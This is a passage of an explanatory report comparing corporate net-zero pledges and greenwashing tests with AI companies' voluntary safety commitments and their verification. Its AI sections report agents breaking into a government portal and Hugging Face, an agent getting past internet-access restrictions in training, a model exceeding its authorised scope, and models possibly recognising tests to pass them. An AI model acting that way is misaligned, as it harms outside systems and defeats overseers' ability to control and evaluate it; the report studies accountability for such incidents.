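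Some information has to stay confidential. If the test questions became public, they could help someone plan an attack, and future models might learn the answers in training. Details of how testers defeated a safeguard would help others defeat it. Companies can also fairly keep unreleased products secret. None of these reasons justifies withholding the score, the date of the test or the version of the model. The Seoul text allows exceptions to publication but does not provide for anyone to check how companies use them. Under the template, a company would enter "confidential" in the cell and show the figure to the reviewers, who would say publicly whether the company's reason for withholding it was valid.

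Choosing reviewers is harder for AI than for climate. Governments nominate the climate experts, so the direct equivalent would be AI companies nominating their own engineers. These engineers would understand the tests best, but would also see a competitor's unreleased models. Staff from government institutes and independent testing groups have less of a conflict of interest, provided that the company under review neither picks nor pays them directly. The auditors in the White House accord could do the same work, but if each company chooses its own auditor, a strict one may lose clients.

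The workload would be small compared with the UN's. If eight experts spent a week at each of 20 companies each year, the visits would take 160 weeks of expert time, roughly the work of four full-time employees. Preparation and writing might double or triple that. A backlog like the one in Bonn would be much harder to excuse with 20 reports a year than with 140.

Reviewers would find it hardest to verify that the list of models is complete. They could compare it with the company's spending on computing and its logs of large training runs, which would probably expose a big omission. They would have more trouble detecting a model that the company made by modifying an older one, since this can take very little computing power. The company could also leave Model 3 listed as "not tested" and use it internally for years without breaking its promise, which covers only deployment. The report would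 only make that use public.

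## How weak net-zero pledges mislead, and the tests devised for them

Greenwashing means making an organisation's climate performance or plans look better than they are. The pledge is often accurate but covers much less than readers assume, like the AI company's promise that left out internal use of Model 3. Researchers and UN experts have devised tests to catch this in net-zero pledges, and most of these tests also expose gaps in AI pledges.

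### How an accurate pledge can mislead

Suppose a shoe company causes 1 million tonnes of emissions a year. Climate accountants sort them into three scopes:

- Scope 1 is the 20,000 tonnes from the company's own buildings and vehicles.
- Scope 2 is the 30,000 tonnes from generating the electricity it buys.
- Scope 3 is the 950,000 tonnes from the rest of its value chain, such as making the materials and shipping the shoes.

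If the company promises net zero "in our operations", the promise covers only scopes 1 and 2, or 5% of its total emissions. The company could spend $250,000 on carbon credits for those 50,000 tonnes, at $5 a tonne, and announce that it had reached net zero without cutting any emissions.

Leaving out scope 3 matters most when the product itself causes the emissions. ExxonMobil announced in January 2022 that it aimed for net zero by 2050, but only for scopes 1 and 2 at the facilities it operates. The pledge excludes the emissions from customers burning the company's fuel, which are far larger than those from producing it.

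Carbon credits, or offsets, let a company pay someone else to avoid or remove emissions. Delta Air Lines promised in 2020 to become the first carbon-neutral airline, then spent about $30 million on credits for 13 million tonnes of that year's emissions. At roughly $2.30 a tonne, this was far cheaper than replacing jet fuel. A credit helps the climate only if the project needed the money to go ahead and the carbon stays out of the atmosphere. Companies are also vague about how much they will rely on removals. Net Zero Tracker's *Net Zero Stocktake 2025* (2025) found that more than a quarter of companies plan to use removals but only 4% have a separate target for them. Without one, readers usually cannot tell how much a company will cut its own emissions.

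A distant deadline lets a company go years before anyone can say it has failed. The Brazilian meat company JBS promised in 2021 to reach net zero by 2040. Its interim target for 2030 covered its own operations and purchased energy (scopes 1 and 2) but not the cattle farms that supply it, which produce most of its emissions. DevelopmentAid's *Corporate climate scorecard 2025* reports that JBS later described the 2040 pledge as "never a promise". Companies that set interim targets often set them too low. According to Trellis' *Steeper corporate emissions cuts needed*, 51 of the world's largest companies planned a median cut of about 30% by 2030, while the 1.5°C goal required at least 43%.

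Companies can also change the baseline. If the shoe company emitted 800,000 tonnes in 2015 and 1 million in 2022, a 50% cut from 2015 leaves it 400,000 tonnes, while a 50% cut from 2022 leaves it 500,000. PepsiCo had promised to cut its scope 1 and 2 emissions by 75% between 2015 and 2030. In 2025 it replaced this with a 50% cut from 2022 and moved its net-zero date from 2040 to 2050. To compare the two targets, readers have to look up the company's emissions in both 2015 and 2022. A new baseline can be legitimate, for example after a merger, but Tatlow notes in *Schrödinger's Net Zero Target* (2026) that companies announce targets with fanfare and often revise them quietly.

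Finally, a company can keep investing in the business that its pledge implies it will wind down. In October 2025, a Paris court found that TotalEnergies had misled consumers by advertising its aim of carbon neutrality by 2050 while it expanded its oil and gas business. NewClimate Institute's *To make progress on climate we need to hold companies to account* argues that few carmakers are moving away from combustion engines fast enough.

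These faults are common even among companies that present themselves as climate leaders. Each edition of the Corporate Climate Responsibility Monitor, which two nonprofits publish, examines 20 to 25 large companies. The latest edition, from 2025, covers technology, fast fashion, food and cars. Carbon Market Watch's *No corporation gets top marks for its climate strategy* (2025) reports that none of the 20 companies in that edition reached even the midpoint grade. NewClimate Institute's *Behind the Corporate Climate Responsibility Monitor* (2026) adds that none of the 55 companies in the four editions has earned an overall rating of "high integrity". The researchers choose the companies rather than sampling at random, so these results don't show how smaller companies behave.

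### The ten recommendations of "Integrity Matters"

In March 2022, UN Secretary-General António Guterres set up a group of 17 experts to define what a credible pledge should contain. The UN High-Level Expert Group's *Integrity Matters* (2022) makes ten recommendations, most of them aimed at a specific fault:

1. The organisation's leaders announce the pledge publicly and include interim targets for 2025, 2030 and 2035.
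2. The organisation sets its first targets within a year. They cover all greenhouse gases and all three scopes, and the short-term ones run for five years or less.
3. Carbon credits do not count towards the interim targets.
4. A public transition plan shows how spending and executive pay fit the targets. The organisation updates it every five years and explains any changes annually.
5. The organisation stops expanding fossil fuels, and ends coal power by 2030 in OECD countries and 2040 elsewhere.
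6. It lobbies for climate policy and not against it.
7. It removes deforestation from its supply chains by 2025.
8. It reports every year in a standard, open format, and independent third parties verify its emissions cuts.
9. Companies and financial institutions invest more in the energy transition in developing countries.
10. Governments turn the voluntary rules into regulation, starting with large emitters.

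The group also distinguished between two claims that companies tend to conflate. A company may call itself "net zero aligned" if a third party has confirmed that its plan fits the 1.5°C goal and that it is meeting its interim targets. It may call itself "net zero" only once it has met its long-term target and balanced any remaining emissions with permanent removals.

The experts thought that some companies with weak pledges wanted only good publicity, while others had underestimated the task or did not yet know what it required. A clear checklist helps confused companies and deprives dishonest ones of the excuse that nobody knew what net zero meant.

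The group had no power to inspect anyone. It left checking to independent verifiers and discipline to the voluntary initiatives that companies join. It said these initiatives should try to bring a failing member back into line, then remove it through a transparent process. But the group found that few initiatives had a clear way to remove members, which is probably why its last recommendation asks for regulation.

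### Race to Zero

Race to Zero, a UN-backed campaign launched in 2020, is one of the initiatives the experts built on. Its criteria ask a member to:

- pledge net zero by 2050 at the latest, with an interim target that reflects a fair share of halving global emissions by 2030;
- publish a plan within a year of joining;
- take immediate action;
- report progress at least annually;
- align its lobbying with the pledge, a criterion the campaign added in 2022.

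Companies join through partner initiatives, such as industry alliances. An expert group reviews the partners, and the partners check their own members. So the organisation that should expel a company often depends on companies for its membership.

Race to Zero's attempt to tighten its criteria showed how little power the campaign had. In 2022 it spelled out that members could not support new coal projects. Within months it withdrew the explicit wording, after financial firms raised concerns about competition law. The Glasgow Financial Alliance for Net Zero, the main umbrella group for banks and investors, then stopped requiring its alliances to work with Race to Zero. The campaign lost both some strictness and some participation, the two goals that Harstad modelled as a trade-off.

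Outsiders can apply the criteria without permission. Net Zero Tracker, a research group that follows the targets of large companies and governments, uses the campaign's minimum requirements as a "starting line". In 2025, only 90 of the 1,245 company targets it examined (7%) met them, up from 4% of 929 in an earlier count. The Blavatnik School of Government at Oxford points out that the number of companies meeting the criteria doubled from 45 in the year to 2025. This is progress, though from a very low base. A company fails if it misses a single requirement, so the other 93% include some fairly good pledges as well as empty ones.

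### Validation by the Science Based Targets initiative

The Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi) is the nearest thing to an official examiner for corporate climate pledges. CDP, the UN Global Compact, the World Resources Institute and WWF founded it in 2015, according to Business Chief's *SBTi Launches New Corporate Net Zero Standard*. A company submits its targets, pays a fee, and learns whether they meet SBTi's published criteria. More than 11,000 companies have set targets this way. Slaughter and May's *SBTi Corporate Net-Zero Standard version 2.0 published* describes SBTi's standard as the general benchmark for a "credible" pledge.

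SBTi published version 2.0 of its Corporate Net-Zero Standard in June 2026. Companies can use it for validation from 1 February 2027 and can still choose version 1.3.1 until 31 January 2028 (SBTi, *The Corporate Net-Zero Standard V2.0 Is Here*). Hans and Mooldijk (2026) compare the two versions in *The SBTi Corporate Net-Zero Standard v2.0*.

| Requirement | Version 1.3.1 | Version 2.0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
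| Long-term net-zero target | Mandatory | Optional |
| Short-term scope 3 target | Mandatory if scope 3 is more than 40% of emissions | Mandatory for large companies, with an option to leave out emissions from customers using the product |
| Offsets towards targets | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| Transition plan | Not required | Required, with approval from the company's highest governing body |
| Phase-out of revenue from unabated fossil fuels | Not required | Companies that have such revenue must commit to it |

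The new version has stricter requirements for planning but looser ones for targets. It makes the net-zero target optional, which is easier to defend than it sounds, because outsiders can learn more from a five-year target than from a promise for 2050. It also lets companies exclude their customers' emissions, which is harder to defend because ExxonMobil's pledge had the same fault.

Hans and Mooldijk worry that the many options will make validated targets hard to compare. Comparison was already hard under the old version. The ultra-fast-fashion company Shein received the same 1.5°C validation as H&M Group, although Hans and Mooldijk find substantial differences in the integrity of the two companies' climate strategies. Investors can tell from a validation that a company has met the minimum, but not how far above it the company is.

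SBTi used to check only companies' targets. Under version 2.0 it will also assess progress at the end of each five-year cycle, but *Introducing the SBTi Corporate Net-Zero Standard Version 2.0* (Watson, 2026) describes this as recognising progress that companies report. Watson, who heads corporate standards at SBTi, also says that companies pursue their targets on a "best-efforts basis". Watershed, which sells climate software, takes this to mean that a company can miss its target and stay in the programme if it has acted in good faith. That resembles the duty of conduct that the International Court of Justice found in the Paris Agreement, except that a company that misses its target can still display SBTi's name.

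SBTi has enforced its submission deadlines more strictly. Companies that publicly committed to setting a target had two years to submit one. In March 2024, SBTi marked the commitments of more than 200 companies as removed for missing this deadline, including the net-zero commitments of Microsoft and Unilever. It could do this because identifying a missed deadline doesn't require judging whether a company tried hard enough.

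### What to ask about an AI pledge

A safety promise that covers only released models is like a net-zero pledge that leaves out scope 3 emissions. An unreleased model can be stolen, misused by employees, or cause damage while running inside the company. The first test is therefore whether the promise covers internal use as well as release. A complete list of models, like the one in the reporting template, would help outsiders check this.

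A reader should also be able to tell when a model has crossed a threshold. "We will not release a model that poses unacceptable risk" fails this test because only the company can decide what is unacceptable. The invented company's 20% limit comes much closer to passing, though it still needs a rule for the margin of error. Many real frameworks specify who decides rather than what result would show that a threshold has been crossed. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) describes one in which the chief executive and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer make the "ultimate determination" about whether its safeguards are sufficient. Outsiders then know who is responsible for the decision but cannot check whether it was right.

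A pledge needs dates so that others can tell whether a company has kept it. Under the climate tests, a pledge should include a target every five years, but an AI company may release several generations of models in that time. Its deadlines should therefore be tied to its models. For example, it could commit to fully testing each model no more than 30 days before release and every six months during internal use. The company should also state when its pledge ends. Companies intended the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) to last until regulation covering substantially the same issues came into force, so readers at least know what was supposed to replace them.

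Outside verification is already common in AI, but evaluators work under poor conditions. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that there are no common standards for how evaluators work with companies or what their reports include. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, agreed to spend five business days on OpenAI's Astra model before its release and got four. According to a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Evaluators have little bargaining power because a company that dislikes their terms can withhold access.

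Evaluators' independence is a further problem. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would provide its first embedded evaluators, who will have access similar to employees'. Accenture separately works with Anthropic to promote its AI tools to companies. NPR found that neither company's press release addressed this possible conflict of interest. The testing nonprofit METR has disclosed that it has a reason to stay on good terms with AI companies, because they give it free computing and access to unreleased models. SBTi has a milder form of the same conflict. It charges the companies it validates, but it has thousands of customers and can afford to lose one, whereas an AI evaluator may work with only a handful of companies.

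Who may change the terms also matters. METR notes that AI developers may update their policies as they learn more about the risks and how to test for them. They should have that freedom, because a threshold written in 2024 may be badly wrong by 2026. But the company should keep the old version online, explain the change, and announce it before a model reaches the old threshold. If the company loosens the threshold only after a model has exceeded it, outsiders have good reason to suspect that the result prompted the change.

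The last question comes from the UN experts' rule on removing members, and concerns what happens to a company that fails.

### How the Seoul commitments and the White House accord score

A promise gets a "yes" in the table only if an outsider could hold the company to it using the shared text alone. The marks for the accord are based on The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*, which quotes nearly all of the accord's text.

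| Test | Seoul commitments (2024) | White House accord (2026) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does it cover internal use? | Partly. The promise covers developing a model as well as deploying it, but does not mention use by the company's own staff. | Partly. Companies will monitor models during training and deployment, but the text does not clarify whether deployment includes internal use. |
| Could an outsider tell when a model crosses a threshold? | Partly. Companies must set thresholds, but they may describe them in words and they judge the results themselves. | No. It has no thresholds. |
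| Are there dates? | Partly. Companies had until February 2025 to publish a framework, with no deadline for anything later. | No. The companies will meet regularly, but no audit or report has a due date. |
| Is there outside verification? | No. Companies only have to explain what part outsiders play, and the answer can be "none". | Partly. Each company must work with an independent auditor or evaluator, but nobody has to publish the findings. |
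| Do the terms limit who may change them? | No. A company can loosen its own thresholds without anyone's approval. | No. It has no procedure for changes. |
| Does anything happen on failure? | No. A company must plan for a model that reaches a threshold, but the text sets no consequence for breaking the promise. | Partly. A board committee must make sure the company fixes problems, but nobody outside the company has a role. |

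Neither text gets a "yes" on any test, although some of these marks could improve. The accord is one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), and its signatories have agreed to develop safety standards together. If those standards set a date for the first audits and required companies to publish the results, the accord would pass the tests for dates and verification.

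A company's own framework can also be stricter than the Seoul text. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores these frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, roughly as the climate monitor assesses net-zero plans. The low scores suggest that the frameworks have filled few of the gaps so far. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) found no public framework for some of the companies it assessed.

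### Tests that do not transfer

The rule against offsets has no direct AI equivalent. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from, so a tonne saved in a forest could in principle cancel one from an aeroplane. An AI company cannot cancel the risk from a dangerous model by funding safety research elsewhere. The research may be valuable, but it should not count towards a promise about that model.

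Interim targets apply only partly to AI commitments. Companies cut emissions to net zero gradually, so one can be halfway there in 2035 and still on schedule. But a company has to stay within a risk threshold from the first day, and a promise to exceed it less often each year would be absurd. Interim dates still make sense for work that takes time, such as improving security against theft.

The test on continued investment also applies differently to AI companies. An oil company that pledges net zero while opening new fields contradicts itself, because the pledge implies that its business will shrink. The Seoul signatories never promised to stop building more capable models, so they can train a larger one without breaking their commitments. A better question is whether a company keeps training a model after its own tests show that the safeguards are not ready.

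AI commitments can be verified in much the same way as climate pledges, but the verification provides weaker evidence. A power station emits the same amount whether or not an inspector is present. AI evaluators told NPR they worry that models may recognize a test and behave better to pass it. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI systems, adds that test results are often a poor guide to behavior in other settings. An auditor who confirms that a company ran its tests honestly has therefore confirmed less than a climate reviewer who confirms an emissions figure. The auditor would also need evidence of how the model behaves in ordinary use, such as a sample of the company's internal logs.

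## Whether companies keep their pledges

A company can write a pledge that passes all these tests and then break it. Researchers can only be sure whether a pledge was kept once its deadline has passed, so some of the best evidence comes from corporate climate targets that ended in 2020. AI commitments are newer and often have no deadline, and studies of them have mostly checked what companies published.

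### Climate targets that ended in 2020

In a *Nature Climate Change* study, Lu and two colleagues (2025) looked for the outcomes of emissions targets that 1,041 companies had set for 2020. The data came from CDP, a nonprofit that collects environmental information from companies. According to Trellis' *The consequences of missing emissions targets?*, the sample covered about 5% of annual global emissions. The shares in the table are calculated from the study's counts.

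| Outcome | Companies | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Met the target | 633 | 61% |
| Missed it | 88 | 8% |
| Target "disappeared" | 320 | 31% |

Companies could drop a climate target by no longer reporting on it or by postponing it. Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) gives the example of Finnair, which promised in 2017 to reduce its emissions intensity by about 17% between 2013 and 2020. In 2020, the airline did not mention this target in its financial statements. It had instead set new targets to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and reach net zero by 2045.

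Among the companies that reported an outcome, only 12% had missed their target. But companies with good results have more reason to report them. The researchers found that 63% of the 117 companies whose disappeared targets were for absolute emissions would have missed them. If that rate held for all 320 disappeared targets, about 290 of the 1,041 companies, or 28%, missed their target. This is a rough estimate, because the other 203 may have done better or worse than the 117.

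Many of the targets were modest, and the pandemic made targets for absolute emissions unusually easy to meet in 2020. The sample also includes only companies that chose to give CDP their data. These factors may help explain why even 28% seems low for promises without penalties.

### Praise for promises, silence about failures

Companies that missed their targets rarely drew attention to it. In *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets*, Lu, Kim and Jiang found 2020 sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 companies that had missed their targets. Only 26 of these companies acknowledged in their reports that they had fallen short, and only 16 did so in plain words such as "missing" or "fail to achieve". None of the 88 companies issued a press release about it.

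The media covered three of the 88 failures, all of which the companies had already admitted in their reports. The researchers found no coverage of the disappeared targets. They also found no significant change in share prices, trading volumes, media sentiment, environmental ratings or shareholder proposals after a company missed its target. Media sentiment and environmental ratings had improved significantly when companies first announced these targets.

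The three companies that attracted coverage were FedEx, Kraft Heinz and Gildan Activewear. Trellis reports that shares in FedEx and Kraft Heinz then fell relative to the market, and that both companies later received shareholder proposals about the environment. Two cases are too few to establish that the articles caused either outcome, but executives who believe they did would find it safest to say nothing about a missed target.

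Investors do react to climate promises, though. *Corporate Emissions Target Announcements* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025), a later study of 2,417 announcements, found that share prices tended to fall in response. They fell more when the company's disclosures were more credible, and the companies whose shares fell most later cut their emissions more. Investors apparently saw a credible target as a future cost. That may also be why they didn't punish companies for missing targets, since a company that misses its target has usually avoided some of the cost.

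### Whether the pledge changes the company

A company that meets its target might have cut its emissions anyway. To try to isolate the effect of pledging, *Corporate Net Zero Targets* (Dietz and Hastreiter, 2026) compares how companies changed after making a long-term net-zero pledge with how similar companies that had not pledged changed. In a group of almost 2,000 large companies, mostly in high-emitting industries, the number with such a pledge rose from 34 in 2019 to 1,276 in 2024.

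One set of emissions data covered about 1,500 companies, and a more precise set covered about 200 of the largest emitters. Emissions generally fell slightly more after a pledge than they would have otherwise, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out no effect. Some of the more demanding management practices improved too, though often starting shortly before the company announced its pledge. Companies that pledged tended to have better climate governance beforehand.

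Dietz and Hastreiter conclude that the pledges are more than symbolic but not immediately transformative. Their emissions data end in 2022 and 2023, when most of the pledges were only a few years old, so larger effects could still appear. For now, a net-zero pledge is better evidence that a company was already paying attention to its emissions than that it will cut them quickly.

### The White House commitments of 2023

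Fifteen AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023, and Apple joined them in July 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous capabilities, protecting model weights and sharing information about risks. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on what they had published by the end of 2024.

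The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using excerpts from the original text. For example, they turned a sentence about research on societal risks into four indicators, one of which was whether the company takes steps to protect children. A company received a point if its own public documents showed that it had met the indicator. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 76% of the scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

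The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%, while Apple came last with 13%. The seven companies that had joined first, in July 2023, averaged 69%, and the eight that joined in September averaged 45%. Scores also varied greatly between commitments:

| Commitment | Average score | Detail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% | Half the companies made no such models and passed automatically; the other half averaged 84% |
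| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Protecting model weights | 17% | Eleven companies scored zero, and none received full marks |

All 16 companies published information about what their models can do, which also helps advertise the models. Only Anthropic published evidence of a programme to detect insider threats, meaning staff who might steal or leak model weights. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the US government.

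These scores measure disclosure rather than conduct. A company with excellent security scores zero if it keeps the details secret, which it may have good reasons to do. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything about their work. But some companies described their security without giving much away, so others could probably publish more than they do.

The scores can also be too generous. Wang and colleagues gave a company credit for a constructive step even when it did something else that worked against that step. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The scores, such as OpenAI's 83% and Apple's 13%, therefore don't show what share of its promises each company kept.

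The scores also cannot show what the commitments achieved. The researchers suspect that the first seven companies scored higher because their practices already matched the commitments more closely. They recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, partly to show what they changed because of it.

### Who delivered the Seoul frameworks

The promise at Seoul to publish a safety framework is easier to check because it specified a document and a deadline. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) gives the deadline as 10 February 2025. Twenty companies made the promise, including four that joined after Seoul.

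Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere, G42 and xAI all published a framework in the ten days or so before the pledge's deadline. That timing would be a strange coincidence if the pledge had no effect, so it is unusually good evidence that the pledge changed their behavior. The pledge deserves less credit for the frameworks of Anthropic and OpenAI, which had published theirs before the Seoul summit.

Some companies were late or delivered only part of what they had promised. An early version of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 11 published frameworks, marks xAI's as a draft and has none from Nvidia, which had joined after Seoul. The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, applied a stricter test nine days after the deadline and found that most of the original 16 companies had missed at least one component of the promise. These included Meta and xAI, although both had published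 a document.

By December 2025, Nvidia had published a framework and xAI had replaced its draft. The table shows the status of the 20 signatories, according to METR.

| Position in December 2025 | Companies |
| --- | --- |
| Published a framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
| Published something narrower | IBM (a summary of its existing AI governance), Samsung (a framework for AI that runs on its devices) |
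| Had not published a framework | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

Twelve of 20 companies (60%) kept their promise to write a policy document, almost the same as the share of companies that met their 2020 climate targets. That is a poor result, because a company can write such a document in a few months at little cost.

Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) had still not published a framework by 3 June 2026, almost 16 months after the deadline, according to Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The index covered nine companies, seven of which had signed at Seoul. The other two, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, never signed and have no framework either.

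Companies also have to put their frameworks into practice after publishing them. The same index records Anthropic and Meta as having done this for most of their policies, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still working on it. Anthropic's rating comes from its own answers to a survey, and the Future of Life Institute says it cannot independently verify companies' claims. The reviewers found that xAI has no procedure connecting a breach of its thresholds to a decision about deployment. A company without such a procedure could release a model that exceeds its own threshold and still cite its framework as evidence that it kept its Seoul promise.

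A company can also change its framework before anyone has checked whether it followed the old version. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework since September 2023, four of them dated between February and May 2026. Anyone checking whether Anthropic kept its promise about a particular model must first work out which version applied at the time.

### An agent in an Australian Medicare portal

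In June 2026, an OpenAI agent (a model that carries out computer tasks by itself) entered a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government was not told until September.

It is hard to say whether this delay broke a promise. The 2023 White House commitments include sharing information with companies and governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards, and the Seoul text also mentions information sharing. Neither sets a deadline for telling a government that a model has entered its systems. An ordinary reader would consider three months far too long, but OpenAI could argue that it complied with both texts.

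Wang and colleagues had given OpenAI full marks for information sharing, including one point for an agreement that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to its models for testing. That agreement is useful, but it does not help a foreign government that needs to know about a break-in. The index published in July, based on evidence from before the incident, recommended that OpenAI commit to notifying authorities when a model crosses a risk threshold. Even that commitment might not have covered this case, since an agent can enter a government portal without crossing any threshold.

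The timing suggests that the pledges had little influence. If OpenAI knew about the entry in June and took information sharing seriously, it would have contacted Canberra within days. By September, OpenAI was under much more pressure. In July, its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, and Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an investigation. This gave OpenAI good reason to disclose other incidents before somebody else did. However, OpenAI may not have discovered the entry until shortly before September, in which case its main failure was in monitoring its agents.

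### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI did hold back some of its work in 2026, as the Seoul commitments can require. There were three main episodes:

- **August:** After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.
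- **September:** On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past restrictions on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped the run and then paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models.
- **October release:** OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the scope it was authorised to act in, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

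The incidents explain the two training pauses better than the Seoul promise does. Each pause came after OpenAI's agents did something the company had tried to prevent. Any company whose product had just broken into another company's systems would have reason to stop and investigate, if only because of possible lawsuits. According to the Associated Press report *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026), OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident that it had additional safeguards. This leaves the decision with OpenAI and gives outsiders no test result to check.

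OpenAI's pledge is an even less likely explanation for its pause because the company had already loosened it. The Future of Life Institute lists OpenAI among four companies that had weakened or dropped their promises to pause unilaterally. OpenAI then did so anyway, which suggests that a company's written policy can understate as well as overstate what it will do.

The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is closer to what the Seoul text describes. OpenAI tested a finished model before release, found a problem and gave up a planned launch. That must have been expensive, and it counts in the company's favor. But OpenAI also had commercial reasons to wait, since businesses are unlikely to trust an agent that exceeds its instructions. A model that customers want but that is dangerous mainly to others would test the promise more clearly.

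### Google and Microsoft on climate and AI

Google and Microsoft have made both climate and AI pledges, so their records show whether a company that keeps one kind also keeps the other. Google aims to halve its emissions from 2019 levels and reach net zero by 2030. Microsoft promised in 2020 to be carbon negative by 2030, which means removing more carbon dioxide than it emits. The emissions figures below come from Google's *Environmental Report* (2025) and Microsoft's *Environmental Sustainability Report* (2025).

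| | Google | Microsoft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Emissions in 2024 | 51% above 2019 | 23% above 2020 |
| White House commitments | 77%, third of 16 companies | 73%, fourth of 16 companies |
| Seoul framework | Published by the deadline | Published by the deadline |

Microsoft's figure is for the financial year that ended in June 2024. Neither company has missed its target yet, because both targets are for 2030. But Google's emissions would have to fall by two-thirds between 2024 and 2030 to reach half their 2019 level. DevelopmentAid reports that the 2025 Corporate Climate Responsibility Monitor rated Microsoft's climate strategy and the emissions targets of Google's parent company, Alphabet, as "poor".

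Much of the difference arises because both companies are building data centres for AI as fast as they can, which uses a great deal of electricity, steel and concrete. Their climate promises therefore conflict with their most important source of growth, and they have been putting growth first. Their AI promises have mostly required them to test models and publish documents, which does not limit how many data centres they build. The Seoul promise to withhold a dangerous model would also conflict with growth, so their good scores on the other AI commitments are weak evidence that they would keep it.

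The comparison is somewhat unfair to the two companies' climate records, because the emissions figures measure results while the AI scores measure disclosure. Both companies would probably have scored well on climate disclosure, since they publish detailed emissions figures every year, which is how outsiders know that their emissions have risen.

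## Quiet retreat from public commitments

Google and Microsoft would face less criticism for their rising emissions if they published fewer figures. Other companies have gone quiet about their climate targets. Some are still cutting emissions, while others have stopped and don't want to disclose it.

Greenhushing means saying less in public about climate targets or progress, whether or not the work continues. A company can also retreat openly, by announcing a weaker target or leaving a group whose members share a climate target.

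| What the company does | What outsiders see | Evidence that identifies it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Says less but keeps working | Fewer announcements | Emissions keep falling, and climate budgets and staffing hold up |
| Says less and does less | Fewer announcements | Emissions stop falling, or an old target vanishes from later reports |
| Revises a target openly | A new target and an explanation | The old and new targets side by side |
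| Leaves a joint initiative | One name fewer on the list of members | Whether the company keeps its own target and policies |

Researchers need data on emissions or spending, ideally from a source other than the company, to tell whether it is working quietly or has given up. They cannot tell by counting its announcements.

### How common is greenhushing?

The term spread through surveys by South Pole, a Swiss climate consultancy. *Going green, then going dark* (2022) covers more than 1,200 large companies with net-zero targets. About a quarter had science-based targets that they did not plan to publicise, yet three-quarters of all the companies said they had raised their net-zero budgets. *Survey finds that most companies across nearly all sectors are going quiet* (2024) covers 1,400 companies. In nine of 14 sectors, most companies said they were deliberately communicating less. Among companies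 that found climate communication as hard as before or harder, 58% planned to cut back.

South Pole sells carbon credits and climate advice, so it benefits if people believe that quiet companies are still investing. Nobody checked the companies' survey answers, and a sustainability executive whose budget is shrinking has a reason to say that the work continues in private.

The nonprofit NewClimate Institute examined more than 70 corporate climate strategies and found no sign of greenhushing. Its *Greenhushing an emerging trend or sign of less greenwashing* instead describes companies withdrawing carbon-neutrality claims that they could not support. Danone, for example, stopped calling brands such as Evian carbon neutral and promised to cut methane from its fresh milk by 30% by 2030. Withdrawing unsupported claims is an improvement, although it hurts companies that sell carbon credits. But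 NewClimate Institute studied published strategies, which are unlikely to reveal targets that companies never published.

Better evidence comes from *Greenhushing and Reputational Threat* (2026), a study of 1,512 companies from 2003 to 2022. Companies that did more on sustainability also communicated more, up to a point, but the most active ones communicated less.

The study explains this with a model in which publicity attracts scrutiny, and even a well-run company sometimes fares badly under scrutiny. Suppose a well-run company passes an outside investigation 80% of the time and a badly run one 40% of the time. The table shows how, with these invented figures, an investigation changes outsiders' belief that a company is well run.

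| Belief beforehand | After a good result | After a bad result | Average change for a well-run company |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 18% | 4% | +5 points |
| 50% | 67% | 25% | +8 points |
| 90% | 95% | 75% | +1 point |

A company that people already trust gains almost nothing from more attention and could lose 15 points. Publicity also costs money, so such a company does best to keep fairly quiet. The data fit this explanation but cannot show why any particular company went quiet. According to Callaway Climate Insights, a separate study by Singh and four colleagues found that up to a quarter of companies greenhush.

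### When the target changes too

Many companies change their emissions targets without saying so. *Greenwashing at major US companies?* (University of St.Gallen, 2026) compared the sustainability reports of 105 large US companies from 2010 to 2021 and found unexplained inconsistencies in 55% of the targets, and in 74% of those in carbon-intensive industries. Some companies changed a target shortly before its deadline or replaced it with a new one. Others announced a target they met within two years, which suggests they chose it after seeing the results.

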